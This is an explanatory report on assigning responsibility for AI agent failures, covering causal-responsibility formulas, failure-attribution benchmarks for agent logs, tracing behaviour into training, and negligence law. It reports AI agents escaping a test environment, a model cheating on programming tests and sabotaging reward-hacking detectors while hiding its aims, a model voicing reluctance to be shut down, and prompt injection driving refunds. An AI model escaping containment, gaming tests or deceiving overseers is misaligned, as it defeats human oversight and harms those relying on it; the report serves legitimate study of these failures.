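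Someone who has to divide a bill needs shares that add up to the total. The usual method is the Shapley value, from game theory. To calculate it here, one adds the attempt and the two open routes one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and assigns the harm to whichever addition completes it. The attempt completes it in four orders and each route in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves that, in its setting, this is the only method under which shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, and a larger contribution never gets a smaller share. But the method lacks performance monotonicity, which means that an agent that performs better does not always get less blame.

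Nobody could collect two-thirds of a bill from the agent. If the company treats the agent's attempt as given and divides the bill between the engineers, each gets half. Chockler and Halpern's score is more useful for deciding what to repair, because a 1 means one change would have been enough and a 1/2 means the company has to make two.

### Blame and what the designer knew

The degree of responsibility depends on what happened, including things that nobody could have known. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility for a person's action, averaged over the situations the person considered possible before acting.

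Suppose a designer left route 1 open and was 80% sure that route 2 was closed. Assume for now that the agent was certain to attempt an escape. If route 2 was closed, leaving route 1 open was decisive and scores 1. If route 2 was open, it scores 1/2. The degree of blame is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9

If the designer reasonably thought there was only a 10% chance of an attempt, whatever the state of route 2, the degree of blame falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, even though the designer's action and the harm are the same in both cases.

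The result depends mostly on how likely an attempt seemed, and on whose estimate the investigator uses. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Judged by what the doctor believed, the blame is zero. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger because it was well documented, which would make the blame high. The same question arises for OpenAI's leaders, who restarted the tests without knowing what other staff had seen. With good internal reporting, they would have put the chance of another escape much higher.

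Degree of blame also depends less on luck than degree of responsibility does. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle holds a live bullet. The person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and everyone else has 0, but if each person thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Two engineers who made equally careless mistakes would likewise get similar blame, even if the agent happened to use only one of their routes.

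Under this formula, oddly, knowing about a colleague's mistake can reduce the designer's blame. If the designer had known that route 2 was open, the degree of blame for leaving route 1 open would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. There is some logic to this, because closing route 1 would then have been less likely to help. It seems wrong for the designer to know about route 2 and tell nobody, but that is a separate decision, and an investigator should give it its own variable and score. Chockler and Halpern also acknowledge that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when there was another.

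### When later decisions respond to earlier ones

In the escape example, the engineers made their mistakes independently. More often, people and software react to what others have done. Engineers may weaken one safeguard because they know about another, as Uber's engineers did when they delayed the car's braking and relied on the operator.

An actual cause is hard to define when one person acts in reaction to another. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps just to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. Under all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote is a cause of the survival, because the victim would die if the antidote were removed and the poisoning held fixed. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern's solution is to ignore imagined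 situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one where the assassin adds poison even without the antidote.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found cases in which this solution is not enough. The framework in their title describes several agents that act step by step, each with only partial information, while chance also affects outcomes. They turn it into a causal model by treating chance as a set of hidden inputs. An analyst can then change one action, hold those inputs fixed, and work out what would have followed. Their new definition of actual causality also accounts for what each agent knew when it acted, so the analyst can tell whether an agent would still have faced the same decision after an earlier change.

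The researchers tested the definitions on Goofspiel, a card game. In most games of a version where the players made 12 moves in total, the 2015 definition mishandled at least two moves by ignoring how they depended on earlier ones, and the but-for test mishandled at least three. Correcting this and a related problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility. The choice of definition can therefore matter a lot when decisions build on each other, although a card game has much clearer rules than a company.

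Dividing responsibility among several mistakes by the same agent raises another problem. If an agent runs four unsafe commands and any one of them would have caused the harm, each command scores only 1/4, while a single unsafe command would score 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose scoring methods under which an agent cannot reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change to prevent the harm.

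Even with better definitions, their approach is limited because several causal models can fit the same probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular case. If an agent escapes in 60% of runs with a route open and 30% with it closed, we cannot tell from those figures alone whether closing the route would have prevented this escape. The analyst has to assume how the chance factors in this run would have played out with the route closed. Responsibility is also hard to calculate because the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of decisions. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, use a tree search to find causes and then calculate responsibility from those it finds.

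### Who could have guaranteed prevention

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a stricter standard. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did.

Jiang and Naumov illustrate this definition with a crash involving Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light with a lorry close behind. The lorry could not have stopped in time even if its driver had braked. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, so on this definition he was responsible and the lorry driver was not. Under Mobileye's rules, the lorry driver would probably be responsible and the uncle would not, because a driver has to leave enough room for the car in front to brake. The results differ because Jiang and Naumov's model starts at the yellow light, when the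 lorry driver could no longer prevent the collision, and so leaves out the earlier decision to follow so closely.

In the escape example, neither engineer could have guaranteed that the agent would not escape, because each needed the other to close a route. Only the agent could have guaranteed it, by not trying to escape. If software cannot be responsible, nobody is. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap, and suggest that for now an AI system's owners and manufacturers should probably answer for what it does. The opposite problem is diffusion, in which several people could each have guaranteed that the harm would not happen, and each can blame the others. For example, if fish die only when two factories both pollute a river, either factory could have saved them by not polluting.

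The order of decisions can create or remove a responsibility gap. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition where a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without consulting, none of them can guarantee a match, so nobody is responsible if they fail. If Ann chooses first and the others see her choice, Bob and Charles could each match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

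Changing which engineer acts first would not help. Both engineers must close their routes to prevent the escape, so whoever goes first still depends on the other, and once one has left a route open, the other can no longer prevent the escape. The company could instead give one person the power to block the test until both routes are closed. OpenAI's new rules on who can approve a restart may do something like this. But Jiang and Naumov assume that everyone knows all the earlier decisions, and a manager who has this power but doesn't know about an open port has no reason to use it.

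Ideally, a company would check its procedures for gaps and diffusion in advance. Jiang and Naumov prove that this is computationally very hard in general, even when each person acts only once and in a fixed order. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither problem is easier in theory than checking for gaps alone. But if only a handful of people have to approve a test, an analyst could go through every combination of their decisions.

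### How people divide responsibility

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how ordinary people make these judgements. In five online experiments, British and American adults read about an AI system and a person who together caused the hacking of bank accounts. The first experiment had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 for causing the losses, for blame, and for being able to foresee them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. The average causal ratings from the second and third experiments were:

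| Scenario | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 |
| Human tells AI to make money; AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI decides both to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking banks | 84 | 56 |
| AI tells human to make money; human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

If neither party would have acted without the other, both are but-for causes, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a responsibility of 1. Participants used some other standard. In the first scenario, they thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, but they still rated the human as much more of a cause.

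The degree of blame comes closer to participants' judgments because it accounts for what a person expected. Someone who orders a hack expects one, while someone who asks an AI system to make money may have no reason to expect one. Participants gave the first person an average blame rating of 87 and the second 50. But the equations are the same whichever party is the human, so no version of the formula explains why a human who carried out an AI's order to hack was rated 84 for causing the losses, while an AI that carried out the same order from a human was rated 62. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse, which fits Hart and Honoré's emphasis on voluntary acts.

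The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the security tests. In both versions, participants held the developer highly and about equally responsible for causing the losses. When the user had only asked for money, they rated the developer about as responsible as the AI that did the hacking. People are therefore willing to trace a harm back to an upstream decision, at least when they are told about it, but real news reports and incident logs often leave such decisions out.

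Mentioning the developer also lowered the ratings of the user who had only asked for money, but it had little effect on the ratings of the AI. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The same user's average causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done nothing different. The formula would still give a 1, because the losses still depended on the request. People's intuitions are therefore a poor standard for testing the formulas, since a company could halve the apparent role of its customers, or of its own staff, by describing its software in more detail.

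### Who chooses the variables

The formulas can be manipulated in the same way. Suppose route 2 consisted of three open ports, any of which would have let the agent out. If the analyst uses one variable for all three, the open package server scores 1/2. If the analyst uses a separate variable for each port, three other things have to change before the server becomes decisive, so its score falls to 1/4. The network is the same in both models, but the engineer responsible for the server would prefer the second because it gives the server a lower score.

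Leaving variables out of a model can do more damage. Several methods for explaining agents' failures, including Shah's, change only the agent's own steps. Sharma built a simple method with the same restriction and ran it on 365 episodes in which the payment system was at fault. The method attributed every failure, and about $114,000 in losses, to the agent. Fixing the steps it identified recovered none of the money. Sharma points out that these errors were inevitable because the model had no variable for a lost message. Similarly, a model with no variables for an agent's training or permissions can't attribute a failure to them.

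Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may blame a crash on the design of the road, a sociologist on the pub near the motorway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up, and all three can be right. But once the analyst has chosen the variables, the equations relating them are claims about what would happen if someone changed a variable, and others can check those claims. The analyst also has to defend the choice of variables, as a lawyer would in court.

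Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, examines how much the choice of variables can change the answer. He proves that an event can switch between cause and non-cause indefinitely as an analyst adds variables, even if each new model agrees with the previous one about the variables they share. This endless switching requires the new variables to take abnormal values. If the analyst ignores situations less normal than what actually happened, and treats it as abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations, a single event that is not a cause can never become one. It can still go from cause to non-cause, as Billy's throw does when the analyst adds a variable for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern advises including variables for how the harm came about, especially if it could have happened in more than one way.

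This is a good answer to the charge that an analyst can prove anything, but it has two weaknesses. The result covers whether something is a cause but not its score, so an analyst can still split route 2 into three ports. Halpern warns that the choice of variables "can be abused". The result also requires a judgement about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock note that "normal" can refer to statistics, convention or moral rules, and for AI agents these may conflict. By July 2026, it was statistically normal for OpenAI's agents to look for a way onto the internet, but doing so broke the rules of the test.

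An investigator can limit the abuse by giving one variable to each decision that a person could have made separately. If one engineer opened all three ports with a single setting, the three openings count as one decision, and the server scores 1/2. If three engineers each opened one port, the server scores 1/4. The investigator should also publish the model, so that the engineers, the company and the injured party can add decisions they think are missing and see whether the score changes.

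## Tracing a failure through an agent's log and its training

After an AI agent fails, the easiest evidence to get is its log, the written record of its run. An investigator can read the log, or have a language model read it, and identify the step where the run went wrong. But the log covers only that run, so if the agent took that step because of something it learned in training, the investigator also needs evidence about how the developer trained the model.

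### Naming the agent and the step

Much of the research on reading logs uses a benchmark called Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents trying to answer real-world questions. In 126 of the runs, software had automatically assembled the team for that one question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents designed by hand. For each run, a method has to identify the agent at fault and the decisive error, which is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

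Three experts spent about 84 hours writing the answers. They divided the runs among themselves, and each marked the 15% to 30% of their labels they were unsure of. They discussed these until they agreed, then checked one another's work. They judged what correcting a step would have done by reading the logs, without making the correction and running the agents again.

The original definition is biased towards early steps because it assumes that after someone corrects a mistake, the later actions are also adjusted "to ensure correctness". Under that assumption, correcting almost any early mistake will rescue the run. In some later papers, the agents instead continue by themselves from the corrected step. This can give a different answer, because the agents may make a second fatal mistake.

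Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a language model as the judge. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or narrowed the search by repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step where the mistake happened. On the runs from Magentic-One, no method found the right step more than 9% of the time.

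Naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) counts an average of 5.7 agents per run in the hand-designed part of the benchmark. There, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong step, which would be little help to a developer who wants to know what to repair.

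Even a crude program can match such a judge. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a program that scores each step for error messages, repetition and drift from the task, then picks the step with the highest score. On the hand-designed runs, the program and a GPT-4o judge each found the right step 17.2% of the time. With only 58 runs, the program's true rate could be from about 9% to 28%.

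### Better readings of the same log

By late 2026, the best methods found the decisive error in about half of the runs:

| Method | Model reading the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in Zhang and colleagues' paper | Various | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT | Qwen3.5-plus | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

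Most of the improvement in identifying the faulty step came from better methods. A newer model that simply read the whole log did only slightly better than the best method in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but the same model scored nearly three times as high when it used DeFA.

In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the model first works out which earlier steps each step took information from. It then lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces how their effects spread, and chooses among them. In one run, an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. The wrong answer first appeared at step 19, when the team said the rankings had five films in common instead of six. DeFA traced the error to step 16, as the experts had.

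*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoTrace, a method that gives the judge less to read. A program trained on successful runs picks the 20% of steps that look most unusual, and the judge sees only those and the steps directly connected to them. This raised the step score of an existing method, CORRECT, from 41.9% to 50.0%. An unusual step isn't necessarily harmful, so the program's choice is only a guide to where to look.

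Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its creators replayed the start of a run, inserted one error and let the run continue, so they knew where the error was (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*). On 300 of these runs, DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.4% on a larger set, using a method that reads a language model's internal activity as it processes the log.

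These figures are weaker evidence about real failures than they seem. Runs in Who&When Pro are short, so a random guess finds the right step about 26% of the time, compared with 6% on the runs from Magentic-One. An inserted error may also be easier to recognise than one an agent made itself. ReCast was trained on other examples from Who&When Pro, and on the Magentic-One runs it found the right step only 33.3% of the time.

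### Searching again

A judge that finds a plausible mistake early in a long log may stop looking. To try to prevent this, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, prompted the judge three more times after its first answer, each time telling it to challenge that answer and examine evidence it had not yet read. In a control condition, they only asked it to reconsider.

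The test used 50 failed runs, with a median record of 286,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The records included the agent's steps, settings, system logs and the grader's output. The researchers scored the judges with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses true causes or names false ones. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 rose from 0.471 to 0.608 when they told it to search, but only to 0.479 when they asked it to reconsider. When told to search, it had opened 98.5% of the important files by the last round, compared with 75.6% in the control condition.

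OpenAI's GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 in both conditions, so the instruction to search did not help it on this test. The instruction did help both models on two other sets of long logs. On short logs, where the judge had already read nearly everything, further questioning made results worse. GPT-5.5's score on part of Who&When fell from 0.516 to 0.437, probably because the repeated challenges led it to change correct answers.

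In one case, the extra files changed the judge's diagnosis. A user had asked an agent to schedule an event, email a friend about it, and reschedule if the friend proposed another time, but the friend's reply never came. The judge first blamed the agent for giving up after about three seconds. It then found in the settings and console log that the agent had waited the full three minutes of simulated time and that the test environment had sent nothing, so it correctly blamed the environment. An investigator with only the agent's steps would probably have kept the first answer.

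### Replacing a step and running again

Even a careful reader of a log may mistake something that merely accompanies failures for their cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found an example in 24,000 runs in which attackers tried to make agents do something unsafe. About 85% of the successful attacks reached the agent through a response from an online service, but about 85% of the tasks delivered their attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are more dangerous. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers could not tell whether attacks through services were more likely to succeed than other attacks.

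An investigator can test whether a step caused the failure by changing that step and running the agent again. The replay methods described earlier do this to estimate the chance of harm from each point in a run. When the aim is to assign the failure to a step, the choice of replacement matters a great deal.

Shah's tool usually reruns a step by letting the same agent decide again. It can also force a particular action, replace what a tool returned, edit the agent's history, or switch to another model from that step onwards. Suppose a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund, and the agent obeys. Rerunning the step that issues the refund will probably change nothing, because the agent has already decided. Rerunning the earlier decision may prevent the refund. If removing the hidden instructions stops the refunds, the cause was in what the agent read.

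Redrawing one step at a time double-counts when a failure needs two bad steps, because changing either one prevents the failure. Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the credit between steps. In an artificial example with two equally important steps and one irrelevant one, the method gave scores of 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, respectively, which is close to the correct result. Shah tested the tool only on artificial examples where the right answer was known. These tests are a sensible first check, but they don't show how well the method works on long runs by real agents.

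*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step was responsible for a failure by replacing it with a better one. Given the step and feedback about the failure, a language model proposes three small corrections. If any of them turns the failure into a success, the method counts the step as responsible. Across four benchmarks, the corrections repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

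The researchers ran the corrected version on only one of the four benchmarks, a set of programming problems. On the others, a model predicted how the rest of the run would have gone. Real reruns therefore confirmed only 201 of the 555 repairs. The published counts for the programming benchmark also do not add up, because 523 passes and 488 failures total 1,011, but there were only 947 problems.

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the repaired step caused the failure. Giving an agent the right answer at the last step makes the run succeed, even if the agent went wrong much earlier. On the programming problems, a rival method that rewrote the whole answer fixed 80% of failures without identifying any step as the cause. Shah's approach shows where this agent might have chosen differently, while CausalFlow shows where a correction would have been enough for the run to succeed. An investigator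 may want both findings but should not report one as the other.

Both approaches depend on restoring the run accurately, and the obvious check, comparing restored copies with one another, can miss an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies of each state always behaved identically. But when the tools failed 20% of the time, the copies differed from the original run in 20 of the 24 cases, because the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

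### When several answers are defensible

All these benchmarks assume that each failure has one right answer, or a short list of accepted ones. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced AI engineers to mark every step that had helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. If one engineer expects them to search the web first and another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code, they will disagree about when the run first went wrong.

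Language models are better at this task than Who&When suggests, according to In and colleagues. They ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it chose them, and compared that ranking with the engineers'. The models did far better than chance. On the harder runs, the best model scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

This is a fair criticism of marking a judge wrong for choosing a step that a competent engineer would also choose. But it doesn't show that the earlier scores were low only because the benchmark was too strict. The models had an easier task because they could earn credit for several steps, and some of the 56.1% are probably mistakes by one engineer. A rerun could settle part of the disagreement by showing whether a proposed correction would have saved the run, but it couldn't show which strategy the agents should have followed.

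When reviewers disagree about which step caused the failure, an investigator can list the candidate steps, how many reviewers chose each one, and what each reviewer thinks the agent should have done. The list takes longer to read than a single verdict, but the developer can see from it which repairs all the reviewers support.

### Causes that the labels leave out

Who&When accepts only an agent and a step as an answer. For the agent that deleted the backups in the earlier example, the correct answer would be the step where it misjudged the folder. The answer could not be that someone had given the agent permission to delete backups, or that the developer had trained it to finish tasks without asking questions.

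Such a benchmark therefore cannot show how often the real cause lies outside the run. Sharma's restricted method had the same limitation and attributed the failure to the agent even when the payment system had lost a message.

Some newer schemes allow for more causes. Raj and colleagues let a judge attribute a failure to the model, the software around it, the test environment or the grader. They also tell the judge that a broken environment remains the cause even if the agent handled it clumsily. Opus 4.8 still found only 5% of the faults in the benchmarks at first. One more round of searching raised this to 50%, with no false positives.

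*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has annotators fill in 38 fields for each failure. One field records whether an error by the company supplying the model ended the run. Another records whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough to undo the mistake. It would not be enough if the agent had already sent an email, for example, because restoring the agent's state doesn't recall the email.

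These extra labels are likely to matter in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 academic works and 100 practitioner records, finds that many apparent model failures began elsewhere in the system. Jarmak does not claim that the review is exhaustive, so it does not show what share of apparent model failures began elsewhere.

Even with these schemes, an investigator who correctly blames the model has only reached the point where the log runs out.

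### Following a habit back into training

Investigators can link a behaviour to training in four ways. They can measure how often it appears in checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They can search the training data for it, or estimate mathematically which training examples influenced it. They can also retrain the model without the suspected cause.

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI used the first two to explain why its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in answers that had nothing to do with them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions. Per answer, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT did without it.

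This pointed to the reward that OpenAI had used to teach the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same problems that didn't. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion whether or not the model had the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also searched the examples it had used to train a later model and found many that contained the creatures. It concluded that the model's rewarded answers had ended up in later training data, which spread the habit further.

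The evidence is good because its parts support one another. Rising rates across checkpoints show when the habit grew, but many other things also change during training. A data search shows that the model could have learned the habit from the data, but not that it did. The check on the reward adds a reason for the habit to grow. OpenAI then removed the reward and also filtered the data, so a later drop in goblins could not show how much the reward and the data had each contributed.

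Goblins are also unusually easy to trace because investigators can search for the word, which they can't do with flattery. OpenAI had weaker evidence when GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

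OpenAI withdrew the update and returned users to an earlier version. The difference between the two versions is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. OpenAI would have had to train versions with each change left out to do that, and it reported no such test. Its explanation is plausible, but it is still the company's own diagnosis. OpenAI's account of training before the July 2026 incident has a similar gap, because it reports rising rates of misconduct without a comparison model.

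### Estimating the influence of one example

A developer cannot retrain a large model once for every document it has read. Influence functions estimate what would happen if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example z and a measure f of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, the estimate is:

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which changing the model's internal settings increases its error on the example fastest, and ∇f is the corresponding direction for the behaviour. H describes how the total training error curves around the final settings. −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the direction in which those settings would move if the example had more weight in training. Multiplying this by ∇f gives the effect on the behaviour.

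*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made this calculation practical for models with up to 52 billion parameters by approximating H. In one test, the researchers looked for the training texts that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a small model, these texts mostly shared words with the statement, while for the largest model they had related themes, and some were stories about machines that want to survive.

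That is a useful lead for an investigator, but it isn't proof. The formula describes a tiny change near the end of training, whereas removing a document from the start could change the course of training. Bae and colleagues (2022) found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that, for neural networks, the estimates often match the results of retraining poorly. The method also suits fixed training texts better than reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own examples and a reward determines which ones count.

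### Training again without the suspected cause

Retraining gives the strongest evidence because the researcher controls what changes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when they instead trained GPT-4o on the same sort of code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as its flaws.

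In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could have the same effect. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early so that the tests appeared to pass without running.

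At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores rose on tests for other misconduct. It did two things nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they simply asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear well behaved while hiding different aims.

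The timing suggests that learning to cheat caused the other misconduct, and the comparison runs are better evidence for this. When the researchers prevented the cheating, the wider misconduct did not develop. In other runs, they allowed the cheating but changed the training instructions to say it was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. As in the experiment with insecure code, what the model learned depended on how the training presented the behaviour. Someone who traced the misconduct only to a reward that allowed cheating would have missed the wording of the instructions, another earlier decision that mattered just as much.

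Later training can also hide where a behaviour came from. After the researchers gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An investigator who tested the finished model only in conversation might have concluded that the cheating had done no lasting damage.

The experiment shows that reward hacking can cause wider misconduct, but not that it has done so in any particular released model. The researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and taught the model how to cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute later tried the experiment with an open model and public training tasks. Its report, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), also describes some wider misconduct, which makes it less likely that the effect was specific to Anthropic's models.

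Retraining measures how often a behaviour occurs, but an investigator usually wants to explain one incident. The rates can still give a minimum probability that a training choice caused it. Suppose a model causes a certain harm in 10% of runs, and an otherwise identical model trained without a faulty reward causes it in 1%. At least nine in ten of the first model's failures then depended on the reward, although nobody can say which ones. The probability that the reward was a but-for cause of a randomly chosen failure is therefore at least 90%.

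The developer would have to train each version more than once to rely on those figures, because two training runs can differ by chance. This would be extremely expensive for the largest models, so developers usually test a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training. The result then applies to the full model only if that model would have responded the same way. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the developer holds the checkpoints, the training data and the rewards.

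## When law and moral philosophy hold someone to an earlier choice

Proving that an earlier decision helped cause a harm does not show that anyone should answer for it. In the school-street example, the car would have missed the child if the vans had parked elsewhere or the city had built the school on another road. Courts need a way to separate those choices from the decision about the car's speed. Moral philosophers need one too, because they want to know when people deserve blame for a harm they could no longer prevent when it happened.

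### From cause to liability

In the United States, someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* when they decide causation. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Restatement's first volume on physical harm in 2010.

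Courts usually test for factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. Suppose the car passed the vans at 20 m/s, while a careful company would have chosen 19 m/s. At 19 m/s the car would have needed about 32 m to stop but had only 30, so it would still have hit the child. The company's carelessness was therefore not a but-for cause of the collision. But because of that carelessness, the car hit the child at about 9 m/s instead of 6, and the company might have to pay for the extra injury.

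The restatement makes an exception when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In its example, two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires merge and destroy a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Both fires count as factual causes, since otherwise neither camper would have to pay. If agents escaped from a test through two routes at once, each left open by a different engineer, neither engineer could avoid liability by arguing that the other route would have been enough. But a fire that reaches the lodge after it has burned down is not a cause of the loss, and the same reasoning rules out an open route that no agent used.

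The claimant must also show that the harm is within the defendant's scope of liability, which many courts still call proximate cause. Under the restatement, people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. If a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe, the hunter is not liable for the injury. Handing over the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, not because she might drop it on her foot. A company that carelessly gives an AI agent access to medical records could be liable if the agent leaks them, but probably not if the agent's work overheats a server and starts a fire.

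Courts in effect use scope of liability as their stop rule. The school's location may be a but-for cause of the crash, but nobody was careless in choosing it, so courts do not trace liability back that far.

### When someone else acts later

Defendants often argue that someone else's later act was a superseding cause, which would relieve them of liability. Under the Restatement, the outcome again depends on the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. A foreseeable later act usually does not relieve the earlier wrongdoer of liability, because the chance that someone would act that way was a reason to take care.

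In *Derdiarian*, a New York case from 1980, a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into a road excavation, where a worker suffered severe burns. The contractor had put up only a flimsy barrier, and blamed the driver. The court rejected this as a complete defence because a proper barrier is meant to stop cars that leave the road. Similarly, developers isolate a test environment because agents may try to get out, so it would be odd if an escape attempt excused a developer who had isolated the environment badly.

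The result is different in Hart and Honoré's example of a smoker who starts a fire with a dropped cigarette, and a second man who deliberately revives the dying flames with petrol. Dropping a cigarette is careless because fire can spread, but hardly because a stranger might bring petrol. Still, deliberate wrongdoing can be one of the risks a defendant should guard against. Attackers are known to hide instructions in emails, so a developer whose assistant has no defence against them may be liable alongside the attacker.

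A court would not need to decide whether an AI agent is more like a person or the wind to apply this rule, because the restatement uses the same test for independent acts and forces of nature.

When several parties are liable, juries in most states assign each a percentage of the fault, a system called comparative fault. The percentages add up to 100, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, and jurors can consider how badly each party behaved.

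### Emergencies of one's own making

Courts make some allowance for people who must act suddenly. In *Cordas*, a New York case from 1941, a taxi driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape an armed robber, and the cab injured a mother and her two children. The court did not find him negligent, because nobody can expect calm judgement from someone threatened with a gun.

This sudden-emergency rule does not protect people from liability for carelessly creating the emergency. Even if the car in the school-street example chose the best available swerve, the company could still be liable for the speed that left it with only bad choices. The claimant would have to prove separately that the speed was careless.

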